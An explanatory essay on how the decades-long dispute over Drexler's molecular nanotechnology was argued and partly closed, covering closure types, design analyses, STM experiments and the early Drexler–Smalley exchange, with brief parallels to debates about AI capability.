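# How feasibility disputes over transformative technology get settled: molecular nanotechnology and lessons for debates about AI capability

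## The claims in dispute and the ways a technical dispute can end

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture things with machinery that positions reactive molecules so precisely that each atom of the product ends up where the design puts it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did most to develop the idea, in the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical *Nanosystems* (1992). Later writers often call it atomically precise manufacturing. Supporters expected very cheap, high-performance goods, and some feared new weapons. Critics, including a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought the machines were impossible.

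Governments later spent heavily on research under the name of nanotechnology, but most of the money went to work other than the proposal. After 2008 the proposal largely dropped out of mainstream science, though nobody had run a decisive test, and experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have reopened part of the dispute. People now argue in a similar way about what AI systems can do or soon will do, again with a great deal at stake and often before anyone can run such a test. The nanotechnology dispute has lasted about forty years, long enough for us to see how such disputes can end or remain unresolved.

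### Positioning molecules instead of mixing them

An atom is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart. Chemists normally put enormous numbers of molecules in a flask rather than handling them one at a time, and heat keeps the molecules moving and colliding at random. Most collisions cause no reaction, because two molecules react only if they meet at the right places, in the right orientation, and with enough energy to get over the barrier between the old arrangement of bonds and the new one.

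The standard formula for the speed of a reaction is rate = A × e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A reflects how often the molecules meet in a suitable arrangement. Chemists steer reactions by choosing ingredients, temperature and catalysts so that the site they want reacts faster than the others. This works very well for small molecules but badly on something like a flat diamond surface, where thousands of sites are chemically identical and a molecule drifting in from solution is equally likely to attach to any of them.

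Mechanosynthesis is chemistry in which mechanical positioning determines which atoms bond and where. A tool holds a reactive molecule against one site and away from the rest. In the formula, this makes A large at that site and close to zero elsewhere, and pushing can also lower E. The ordinary rules of chemistry still apply, so the molecule's new bond must be more stable than the one holding it to the tool. The tool also must not wobble enough to reach the neighbouring site instead.

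### Three claims of rising strength

People who argue about whether molecular nanotechnology works are often arguing about different claims. The reaction claim is that a single reaction can be made to happen at a chosen position. For example, a probe could carry two carbon atoms to a particular spot on a crystal and leave them bonded there. The machine claim is that molecular machines can perform such reactions repeatedly. For example, an arm some tens of nanometres long could build a gear out of thousands of small additions with nobody correcting it. The factory claim is that very many such machines, working in parallel, can make large products cheaply, and it is usually illustrated by a desktop box that produces a laptop computer.

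Evidence for a weaker claim need not support a stronger one. Suppose a positioned reaction succeeds 99 times in 100, which would be a fine laboratory result. A part that needs 1,000 such steps in a row, with no means of catching errors, would come out perfect about once in 23,000 attempts. Going from one machine to a factory is just as hard. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms every second would need well over a billion years to assemble that gram, so making it in an hour would take some 14 trillion machines, all of which would need material, power and cooling. The factory claim could still be true, but somebody has to argue for error rates, parallel working and cost separately, because a successful reaction doesn't settle any of them.

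A working nanofactory would prove all three claims, but a proof that nanofactories can never be cheap would not disprove the reaction claim.

Ben Snodin, a researcher who has studied the technology's likely consequences, draws a similar distinction. "Core" atomically precise manufacturing is any system of nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically exact products. The "complex" kind adds very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum, performs many operations a second and feeds progressively larger assemblers. For the "consequential" kind, the products must also cost $1,000 a kilogram or less, and the machinery must be able to produce its own weight in three days. Ribosomes, the structures in living cells that join amino acids into proteins, already meet the core definition, but nothing in nature provides similar evidence that the other two kinds are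 feasible. Snodin's rough guess was a 50% chance that complex systems are feasible and, if they are, a 10 to 50% chance that consequential ones are too, which implies an overall chance of 5 to 25% for consequential systems.

### Possible, buildable, affordable

A second distinction applies to all three claims. Something is physically possible if it violates no law of nature. It is buildable by a known route if people can name the steps from present tools to the finished thing and have reason to think each step will work. It is affordable by a given date if, by then, someone could carry out those steps and run the result at a price somebody would pay.

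A technology can be possible, and even buildable, without being economical. In 1980 a group at Berkeley that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg used a particle accelerator to turn a minute quantity of bismuth into gold. The alchemists' goal was therefore achievable, but at a cost vastly greater than the gold was worth.

People in these disputes easily switch between these meanings. Snodin put the chance that some form of advanced nanotechnology is feasible in principle at 20 to 70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4 or 5%. An enthusiast could cite the first estimate and a sceptic the second without disagreeing.

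Capability claims about AI, meaning statements that an AI system can, cannot or will be able to do a specified kind of task, divide in the same way. The claim that AI could run a company's accounts might mean that some possible program could do it, that developers would build such a program by enlarging today's systems with existing training methods, or that a firm will be able to buy the service for less than a bookkeeper's wage by 2030. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and think the last very unlikely.

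### Three kinds of evidence

An existence proof is a working example, natural or artificial, that shows something of a given kind is possible. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. The weak point is always whether the proposed thing is of the same kind as the example. Birds flap, weigh little and repair themselves, so they did not show that a rigid machine carrying a passenger could fly.

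A design analysis uses calculations to argue that a device nobody can yet build would work if built. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space, more than half a century before one put a satellite into orbit. Such an analysis can be much more specific than an existence proof. But it is only as good as its assumptions and its list of things that might go wrong, and it can be correct without showing how to make the parts.

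A demonstration consists of doing the disputed thing in front of instruments or witnesses. It is the strongest of the three for what it covers and often weak beyond that. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, which lasted twelve seconds, ended the argument over whether a powered aircraft could leave the ground under control, but it was almost no help in predicting the price of transatlantic air travel.

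Existence proofs and design analyses mainly provide evidence about what is possible, while demonstrations mainly provide evidence about what people can build. Evidence about cost tends to come last, from people who have made the thing many times.

### How controversies close

Scholars who study scientific disputes call the end of a controversy its closure. The word covers a good deal more than finding the right answer. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Scientific Controversies*, a volume edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan that grew out of a project of 1978 to 1982 with more than thirty participants. In its first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp defines closure as an outcome, the termination of a controversy, and notes that a controversy can terminate short of the truth. Jordi Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las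 controversias?*, sets out Beauchamp's five types:

- A dispute closes by sound argument when evidence and reasoning show that one side is right. Jean Perrin's measurements of tiny particles jostling in liquid, from 1908 on, did this for the existence of atoms.
- It closes by consensus when the people involved accept the results so far as good enough, without a conclusive argument. By 1975, as Nautilus recounts, physicists had agreed that Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves was unsubstantiated, although Weber had not.
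- It closes by procedure when some body follows rules laid down beforehand for ending it. The National Academies give the definition of brain death as a case in which the findings of public commissions carried authority and shaped policy.
- It dies a natural death when the participants lose interest, move to other problems or die themselves. Vallverdú cites Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi, who disagreed about whether nerve cells are separate or form one continuous net.
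- It closes by negotiation when the parties strike a bargain that suits them. In 1987 the American and French governments agreed to share the credit for discovering HIV, along with the royalties from the blood test.

These endings differ in how much evidence they give an outsider about who was right. Sound argument is a reason to believe the winners, and consensus is usually a fair one. A procedure can settle what hospitals do without resolving the underlying question. *When does life end?* describes more than fifty years of expert debate on the definition of death, still without agreement. A dispute's natural death gives the least evidence. Cajal and Golgi never agreed, but in the 1950s electron microscopes showed the gaps between nerve cells, confirming that Cajal had been right. Scientists who privately decide that an idea is hopeless also gain little by publishing their reasons, so an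 outsider can't tell from their silence whether they have good objections.

Other scholars have described further ways a dispute can end. Wiebe Bijker, a sociologist of technology, described closure by redefinition, in which the parties decide the original problem was badly posed and replace it with another. The sociologist Allan Mazur held that a public controversy over science closes once a political position wins, whether or not scientists have settled the question. Both accounts may apply to nanotechnology, since the term changed meaning as funding arrived.

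People can also disagree about which type of closure took place. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards (1995) give the example of the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron, who claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or ease cancer. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. On one account, these results closed the dispute by sound argument. Martin and Richards prefer a different account. They argue that the specialists designed the trials around their own view of how a cancer drug ought to act and so did not test the specific claims, and that the medical profession then closed the matter by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further tests. Whichever account is right, a negative test settles a dispute much more cleanly if the losing side agreed beforehand that it was the right test.

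A single controversy can also close in several ways at once, or close and reopen. Vallverdú's main case is the artificial sweetener saccharin, which people fought over from the 1880s until 2000. In 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt, whose doctor prescribed it daily, told the government's leading food chemist that anyone who thought it harmful was an idiot. European governments that had banned saccharin allowed it during both world wars, when sugar was short, and banned it again in between. Vallverdú also describes closure by imitation. When the United States banned a rival sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, Sweden and Finland prepared to follow within 72 hours without running their own tests. The three countries appeared to agree on the evidence, but only the United States had examined it. Vallverdú therefore prefers to speak of a "field" of linked controversies, each with its own participants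 and ending. That description suits molecular nanotechnology, where an experiment could settle the reaction claim while people stop arguing about the factory claim.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more radical conclusion from the case of Weber's gravitational waves, that experiments cannot close a controversy by themselves. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras summarise his reasoning as a circle in *The experimenters' regress* (2002). Only good instruments can generate facts, but scientists can recognise an instrument as good only if it produces facts, so no formal test of whether it works is independent of its results.

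Weber used aluminium cylinders two metres long, with sensors meant to detect a change in length of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton. Other groups built detectors and failed to find what Weber had found. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) reports that Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, picked up one pulse, most likely noise, in six months with a similar detector. Garwin's result counts against Weber only if Garwin's detector was working. The most direct way to check that would be to see whether it detected gravitational waves, but the dispute was about whether there were any to detect.

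Scientists usually get around this problem by calibrating the instrument, which means feeding it an artificial signal of known size and checking whether it responds. Allan Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, replies to Collins that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical, since in most experiments nobody seriously doubts that the artificial signal adequately represents the real one. Franklin also uses one of Collins's own cases against the theory. Collins had followed a scientist's struggle to copy a laser, and conceded that there was never any doubt about whether a laser was working.

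Franklin's argument is stronger for most of physics, and later evidence has strengthened it. *Selected topics on* (2025) reports that far colder and more sensitive detectors ran from 1996 to 2013 without finding Weber's events, and attributes those events to a faulty statistical treatment of thermal noise. Physicists did detect gravitational waves directly in 2015, but the waves were much too faint for Weber's cylinders to pick up. Weber's claim to have detected them was still wrong, so the later success of an idea does not vindicate every earlier claim made for it.

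Still, the regress is a problem when an instrument is working at its limit and people can see the result only through that instrument. By that measure, the factory claim would be the hardest of the three to achieve but the easiest to recognise as proved, because a kilogram of finished product is about as hard to mistake as a laser beam. Detecting whether one molecule has bonded at one site is closer to Weber's situation, and the experimenters need some independent check on their probe's readings. People who test AI systems face a similar problem. When a system fails a task, they have to decide whether it lacks the ability or whether they set the task up badly, and a later success with a better set-up can settle that in a way that another failure cannot.

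## 1959–1999: the design case for molecular nanotechnology and its first critics

On 29 December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman told a meeting of the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that nothing in physics prevents people from arranging matter atom by atom. Caltech's magazine printed the lecture two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Feynman suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which would build even smaller ones, until a billion tiny factories were working at once. One listener later recalled that most of the audience thought Feynman was trying to be funny.

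Scientific papers rarely cited this lecture in its first two decades, although many histories treat it as the origin of nanotechnology. In *Apostolic Succession* (2005), the anthropologist Chris Toumey found three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, including one that called Feynman's idea of storing data in single atoms "completely vacuous". Annual citations reached double figures only in 1992, once nanotechnology had become fashionable and journals had begun reprinting the text. Toumey also wrote to the people behind the main instruments, and found that Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer had not read the lecture when they invented the scanning tunneling microscope (STM). The STM images single atoms with a probe held within about a nanometre of a surface, and can also move them.

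Citation counts miss unrecorded influence, but here the inventors' own accounts are consistent with them. Feynman's son Carl told Toumey that he could think of nobody who had entered the field because of the lecture, "except for Drexler". Even Drexler had begun forming his ideas before he read a mention of the lecture in a physics magazine. The lecture gave molecular nanotechnology a famous precursor but contained no worked design for a molecular machine, so critics had to answer Drexler's case.

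### Building up from proteins

Drexler was at a space laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he published *Molecular engineering* (1981). The paper starts from proteins, the chains of amino acids that cells assemble from genetic instructions and that fold into definite shapes. Biologists could already put an artificial gene into a bacterium and get a new protein out. Drexler proposed learning to design proteins that would fold into machine parts. The parts would drift in water and stick together where their surfaces matched, as the fifty-odd proteins of a ribosome do in a test tube. The finished machines would position reactive molecules to build a second generation of machinery from much stiffer material, with strong bonds running in all three dimensions. These stiffer machines could work in a vacuum, with molecules so reactive that water would destroy them.

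Drexler thought designing a new protein was easier than predicting how a natural one would fold. Chemists in 1981 could not make that prediction from a protein's amino acid sequence, which made design seem hopeless. But natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not chemists can predict how, while a designer can pick only the predictable ones. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if just one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, the designer would still have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

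Other scientists could test this part of the argument, and it held up well. By 1988 Lynne Regan and William DeGrado had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch. Drexler noted that year that alpha-4 took 22 kilocalories per mole to unfold, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. DeGrado started work before seeing Drexler's paper, but another protein designer, Carl Pabo, told Toumey that the paper was a key motivation for him. Software that could predict most natural folds arrived only around 2020, more than thirty years after alpha-4.

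Drexler had much less evidence for the later steps. He matched parts of ordinary machines with parts of cells, such as cables with collagen fibres and electric motors with the rotary motor of a bacterium's tail. He said he was arguing by analogy, and added that people accept without proof that a clock could be made of zirconium. But people have made many clocks, and nobody had seen a protein machine build anything like diamond one small piece at a time. His main reason for expecting it was that chemists already make a wide range of molecules and would make more if they could choose the site of each reaction. He also wrote that a sceptic would apparently need some general principle that rules out every route. That asks too much of sceptics, since a plan can fail on several unrelated details.

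### What the ribosome shows

Supporters have cited biology as an existence proof ever since. The Works in Progress article *Nanotechnology's spring* calls it "an irrefutable proof of concept", and Zyvex, a company founded to build Drexler's assembler, describes life as empirical proof that molecular machines work.

The ribosome is the best example. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one of twenty amino acids. Carrier molecules, each loaded with one amino acid, bump into the ribosome at random until one matches the triplet. The ribosome holds the new amino acid against the end of the growing chain, a bond forms, and the strand moves along by three letters. A bacterial ribosome can add about twenty amino acids a second, and perhaps one in several thousand is wrong.

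So programmed assembly of molecules is possible in principle. Molecular machines can follow a program, join small molecules in the order it specifies, and do this in enormous numbers. Cells also show that errors need not pile up. If a machine makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps and its checking system misses one mistake in 10,000, only one error per 100 million steps gets through. Drexler cited DNA copying in some organisms, where the final rate is about one error in 10¹¹.

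Drexler's second-generation machines would differ from the ribosome in almost every other respect. The ribosome makes one kind of bond, between building blocks that other enzymes have prepared. It works in water and relies on random collisions to bring its materials. It sets the order of the links in a floppy chain, which then folds by itself, so the ribosome never has to place an atom at a chosen point on a solid. Drexler wanted stiff arms that would work in a vacuum, each perform around a million operations a second, and build many kinds of solid objects, and the ribosome is not evidence that such arms can exist.

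The absence of molecular robotic arms from nature is not evidence that they are impossible. As Drexler pointed out, the same reasoning would show that bone is a better structural material than graphite composite. Evolution only produces what it can reach through small, useful steps. Drexler needed a design analysis to argue from the existence of the ribosome to the feasibility of such an arm.

### Assemblers and a chemist's objections

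In 1981 Drexler wrote that one "may speculate" that positioned chemistry could make most structures of technological interest. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described assemblers, small programmable devices that would position reactive molecules and also build copies of themselves, so that people would only have to make the first one. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Chris Peterson founded the same year, quotes the book's best-known promise in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, that assemblers "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". The book also discussed medical repair machines, extreme abundance and weapons. It brought the idea a large audience but also gave critics a much broader claim to attack.

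Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, criticized molecular nanotechnology in the *Whole Earth Review*. The magazine's editor remarked that public criticism of the science had until then been "nonexistent". *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) reported what chemists at MIT thought, and the magazine published Drexler's and Garfinkel's replies to each other.

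Some objections were that atoms would not behave like wooden balls. Garfinkel wrote that an arm could probably pick up a lone atom, since lone atoms stick to nearly anything, but would have great trouble letting go of it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally hold reactive groups of atoms, rather than lone atoms, against a workpiece, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to it. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested otherwise. This clarification made the proposal look more like ordinary chemistry.

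Garfinkel also asked how a machine could find its materials, since any X-rays with a wavelength short enough to image a molecule would break the machine that emitted them. Drexler agreed that assemblers would not look for their materials. He said that molecules would diffuse into binding sites shaped to fit them, as they do in cells, and a conveyor would carry them to the assembler's arm in a known position.

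The exchange over a single molecule went best. Rick Danheiser, a chemistry professor at MIT, objected that some rings in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer "can't possibly exist". They resembled cyclobutadiene, a square of four carbon atoms that begins reacting with itself at about 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler answered that the reaction happens when two of the molecules meet, and that a machine would hold them apart. Danheiser had named a structure and a way for it to fail, and by Drexler's account, he agreed with Drexler's answer after one phone call.

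Drexler gave a weaker answer to Garfinkel's best question, which was about how to handle different molecular fragments. In cells, nearly every fragment needs its own specially shaped protein. Drexler said that arms would swap between specialised tools with a standard handle, and that a long series of simple operations can make a complicated product. Garfinkel objected that this restated the problem of how a limited set of tools could build a wide variety of things. Drexler replied that organic chemists, living organisms and home workshops all do this. They do, but each makes only certain products, and nobody had shown which products a set of molecular tools could make. Supporting the claim of "virtually any stable pattern" would have required a list of the reactions those tools could carry out.

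Robert Silby, another MIT chemist, had a more basic worry. He told Garfinkel that molecules vibrate and bend, so they will not act as Drexler's mechanical drawings require. Drexler said that everything vibrates and that the question was how much, which one can calculate.

### How far a tip wobbles

Drexler published his calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of a Stanford course and his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The book begins with the physics of small machines, including wobble, placement errors, friction and heat. It then works through bearings, gears, pumps, mechanical computers and manipulator arms to a complete manufacturing system, and ends with possible ways to develop such a system from the laboratory techniques of the time.

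The wobble calculation treats the arm that holds a tip as a spring. Its stiffness k_s is the force needed to push the tip sideways by a given distance, and pushing it by x stores an energy of ½k_s x². Heat keeps the tip jiggling, and at temperature T it supplies an average energy of ½k_BT in each direction, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Setting these equal gives the typical sideways error:

σ = √(k_BT/k_s)

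At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is √(4.1 × 10⁻²²) metres, or 0.02 nanometres. That is about a seventh of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

A typical error that small does no harm. What spoils a product is the rare large swing that carries the tip towards the wrong atom. The chance of finding the tip at a distance d from its target falls off with the factor exp(−k_s d²/2k_BT). If the arm is equally stiff in both sideways directions, this factor is exactly the fraction of the time that the tip spends more than d away. For a miss of 0.1 nanometres at room temperature it gives:

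| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical wobble σ (nm) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 420 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 30 billion |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre reduces the typical wobble by less than a third, but it makes a miss about 175,000 times rarer, because the chance of a miss depends exponentially on stiffness. This is why Drexler cared so much about stiff materials. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that his smallest assembler design contains about 20 million atoms and can tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, while he expected mature systems to reach one in 10¹⁵. If wobble were the only source of error, stiffnesses of about 15 and 29 newtons per metre, respectively, would be enough to achieve these rates.

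Those figures look realistic for a short, thick arm made of diamond. The sideways stiffness of a rod grows with the fourth power of its thickness and shrinks with the cube of its length, so short, thick arms are far stiffer than long, thin ones. Drexler's arm was about 100 nanometres tall and 30 thick. A solid diamond rod of that size has a stiffness of more than 100 newtons per metre, which leaves a large margin for the stiffness lost at joints. Protein is a few hundred times less stiff, and a protein rod of the same size would wobble by around 0.1 nanometres, most of the distance to the next atom. Enzymes and ribosomes can work despite being soft because they hold the reacting molecules in a close-fitting pocket instead of at the end of a long arm.

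The calculation is a good reply to Silby, but it doesn't cover the chemistry. Even a perfectly centred tip might pull an atom out of the surface instead of adding one, or withdraw with its cargo still attached. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours to bond with than atoms inside, and on bare silicon and diamond they often pair up into new patterns, so the target site may have moved or may not exist. The first arm and its tip would also have to be built to atomic precision without the help of such an arm. Drexler discussed all these problems elsewhere in the book, but he had no formula for any of them as dependable as the one for wobble.

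### Designing with wide margins

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It uses only well-established physics. Where a quantity is uncertain, the designer assumes an unfavourable value and adds a generous margin. If an arm needs a stiffness of 15, for example, the designer specifies 30, so the design still works if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. The result is a lower bound on what future technology could do. His model was early rocketry, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). He told Garfinkel that nobody would ever build his devices, because the tools did not yet exist and people who later had them would also have better designs.

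Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, defended the method early on. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) compared it with the branch of computer science that proves what computers can and cannot do and leaves building them to others. Szabo wrote that nanotechnology needed no new scientific discoveries, and that none would overturn designs based on such mature theories.

A design margin protects against a number that turns out worse than expected, but not against a failure the designer never thought of. Critics face a related problem. Garfinkel wrote that it is "impossible to prove that something cannot exist", and that if he found a fault in one arrangement of atoms, Drexler could always draw another. Freitas and Merkle, who support the proposal, accept that some part of any preliminary design will almost certainly prove unworkable. An engineer sees a replaceable part as a strength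 of the design, but a theory that survives the failure of any of its parts looks unfalsifiable to a scientist.

Szabo later came to agree with much of this complaint. In *Falsifiable design*, Szabo (2007) argued that agreement with known physics is enough in computer science and very simple physics, such as spacecraft orbits, but falls far short in chemistry. He pointed out that patent law demands far more detail about a chemical process than about a mechanical device, because chemistry is harder to predict. He concluded that designers who want to influence important decisions should list every untested assumption and propose experiments that could disprove it. He also blamed the critics for demanding plans that could be built with present tools. In a comment under the essay, he described Drexler's proposal as one big chemical uncertainty, mechanosynthesis, surrounded by much more predictable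 mechanical engineering and software.

The charge that the designs were untestable seems fair when applied to the proposed factory, but not to its chemistry. Nobody in the 1990s could test an assembler, but a laboratory could in principle test one of its reactions, and a long run of failures with well-made tool tips would have counted heavily against the whole scheme.

A lower bound on what a technology can do also doesn't show when it will arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but guessed that the world had come only 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, which would leave one to three centuries to go. Politicians could also easily take "possible" to mean "buildable". When Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, Senator Al Gore summed up his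 message as "all of the basic research breakthroughs" being already in hand, with only applications remaining, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

### Moving single atoms

While Drexler was doing his calculations, other people had begun to move atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) brings a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap. This current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can trace single atoms by raising and lowering the tip to keep the current steady. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that ceramic elements, which change shape slightly under a voltage, move the tip by less than a nanometre at a time.

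Binnig and Rohrer built the STM at IBM's laboratory near Zürich, but the famous experiment took place at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California, where Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. *Nature* published the result on 5 April 1990. The tip pulled each atom along by weak attraction at 4 kelvin, where k_BT is 75 times smaller than in a warm room. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms stayed in place because of the cold rather than ordinary chemical bonds. The experiment proved that people could put an atom where they wanted it, but it did not involve the chemical reaction that mechanosynthesis needs.

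Joseph Lyding and colleagues at the University of Illinois came closer in 1994. They took a silicon crystal with a hydrogen atom capping each surface atom, and used electrons from an STM tip to knock off the hydrogen along chosen lines about one nanometre wide. When they let in oxygen, it reacted with the bare silicon but not with the capped surface. They had chosen where a reaction would happen to within a few atoms, but the tip only removed the hydrogen, and the oxygen molecules still arrived at random.

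In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho of Cornell University joined a chosen molecule to a chosen atom. They scattered iron atoms and carbon monoxide molecules on silver at 13 kelvin, lifted one of the molecules onto the tip of their microscope, carried it to an iron atom and bonded it there. Then they added a second molecule to the same iron atom. They could check the result without relying on the shape of the image, because the current through the tip revealed how the product vibrated, and a bonded molecule vibrates at characteristic frequencies.

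Lee and Ho's result was the best evidence for the reaction claim before 2000. They demonstrated one easy reaction, driven partly by voltage, at a temperature where almost nothing else moves. The product contained five atoms, whereas Drexler's smallest assembler would have needed 20 million, in stiff solids with far stronger bonds. No laboratory had built even a small piece of such a solid this way.

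The experimenters mostly wanted nothing to do with the larger proposal. Rohrer told Toumey that Drexler had had no influence on his work. Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Their opinion is weak evidence about assemblers, since moving xenon atoms does not make someone an authority on diamond chemistry. It does mean that the people with the best tools had little interest in using them to test Drexler's designs.

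### The quarrel in the magazines

Criticism became louder in the mid-1990s without becoming much more technical. In 1995 the chemist David Jones reviewed a popular book about Drexler and his followers in *Nature*. He objected that single atoms of useful elements are so reactive at room temperature that they would combine with the air, with water or with the assembler itself. He also asked how assemblers would get their energy and instructions, and how they would know where they were. These were reasonable questions to raise about the book, but Drexler had told Garfinkel five years earlier that assemblers would not handle loose atoms, and *Nanosystems* had sections on power, information and the sorting of molecules. Jones might well have found those sections unconvincing, and it would have been useful to have a chemist's reasons.

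*Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a six-page story in *Scientific American*, drew far more attention than the previous round of the dispute. It contrasted the "nanoists" and their hopes of global abundance with laboratory researchers who doubted them. In a letter that the Foresight Institute published, one reader complained that Stix had made fun of people instead of discussing the science, and had ended by comparing nanotechnology to a cargo cult. Feynman had used that phrase for work that looks like science but lacks the substance. His son Carl wrote in to object to the magazine's use of his father's name.

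Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox and a director of the Foresight Institute, posted a rebuttal of the entire article on the web. According to the institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, a partisan chronology, the magazine then demanded that the institute stop quoting the story online, and its editor sent a defence with no technical content. For several weeks the two sides argued about copyright and the standards of science journalism. A year later the magazine reported on its website that researchers at NASA had simulated gears made from carbon nanotubes, and called molecule-sized machine parts "certainly plausible". The institute took this as a vindication, although the simulation was only another design analysis.

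By the end of the 1990s, supporters and critics of molecular nanotechnology were hardly arguing with each other. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the institute's conference of November 1998, where more than 120 of about 300 participants came from university or government laboratories and a Nobel laureate gave the keynote. Drexler told the audience that "there is no controversy", because he had asked for technical criticisms and none had held up. Nobody in the audience objected. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Richard Smalley, the Nobel-winning chemist who would publish his own objections in 2001, called Drexler "almost a bystander".

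Drexler read too much into the silence. Researchers had reasons to avoid the subject that were unrelated to whether he was right. Some of the scientists Garfinkel approached in 1990 refused to comment on what they regarded as science fiction. Others stayed away because of the institute's close ties with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology".

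A careful check of *Nanosystems* needed somebody to pay for it or organise it. *Engines of Creation* had proposed "fact forums", structured hearings on disputed technical questions. Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) suggested a more conventional "careful and objective technology feasibility assessment" in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. They wrote that the field was too immature for a credible road map and that much basic research remained before anyone could realistically judge its long-term prospects. They thought an assessment could still encourage useful near-term work and guard against surprises from abroad. Nobody had carried out such an assessment by the end of the decade.

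## 2001–2003: the exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms. He was friendly towards molecular nanotechnology at first, and gave the keynote talk at the Foresight Institute's 1997 conference. But in 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that assemblers would never exist. Drexler answered in open letters, and in December 2003 the American Chemical Society's news magazine published an exchange between the two.

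### What Smalley thought in 1997

In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked Smalley after the keynote talk what was keeping people from building universal assemblers. Smalley named two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A robot that places atoms needs fingers smaller than the atoms, and it has to be able to release the atoms. He said that 10 or 20 atoms are critically involved in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so there are up to 60 motions to control. A bare finger could not control them all, but with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger, he said, "then I think you can do it".

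Drexler's tools come fairly close to this description. The arm he proposed would end in a group of atoms chosen to make one particular reaction easy. So in 1997 the two men seem to have disagreed mainly about how hard the chemistry would be.

### Never

Smalley's two-page essay, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, appeared in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. The subtitle was a question about how soon we would see Drexler's robots, followed by "The simple answer is never." Hal Finney (2001), who sent long excerpts to an online discussion list, wrote that the article had nothing really new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms. Smalley repeated his two objections from 1997 but now called both problems "fundamental" and left out the enzyme at the fingertip.

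Smalley began by calculating how fast assemblers could make a product. Making 30 grams takes about 6 × 10²³ atom placements, so one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years. But if each assembler contained a billion atoms and could copy itself in one second, 60 doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which together could make 50 kilograms every second. Smalley concluded that Drexler's plan needed machines that reproduce, which were the kind people feared.

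Drexler and seven co-authors posted a rebuttal that year. They pointed out that *Nanosystems* assumes a million operations a second, a thousandth of Smalley's figure, and that diamond-like machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They were right about the book, but the correction changes little, because the lower speed would not be an obstacle if assemblers are possible at all. At that speed, a machine of a billion atoms would copy itself in 17 minutes, and 60 doublings would take 17 hours. The resulting machines could still make 30 grams in less than a second.

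### Fat fingers

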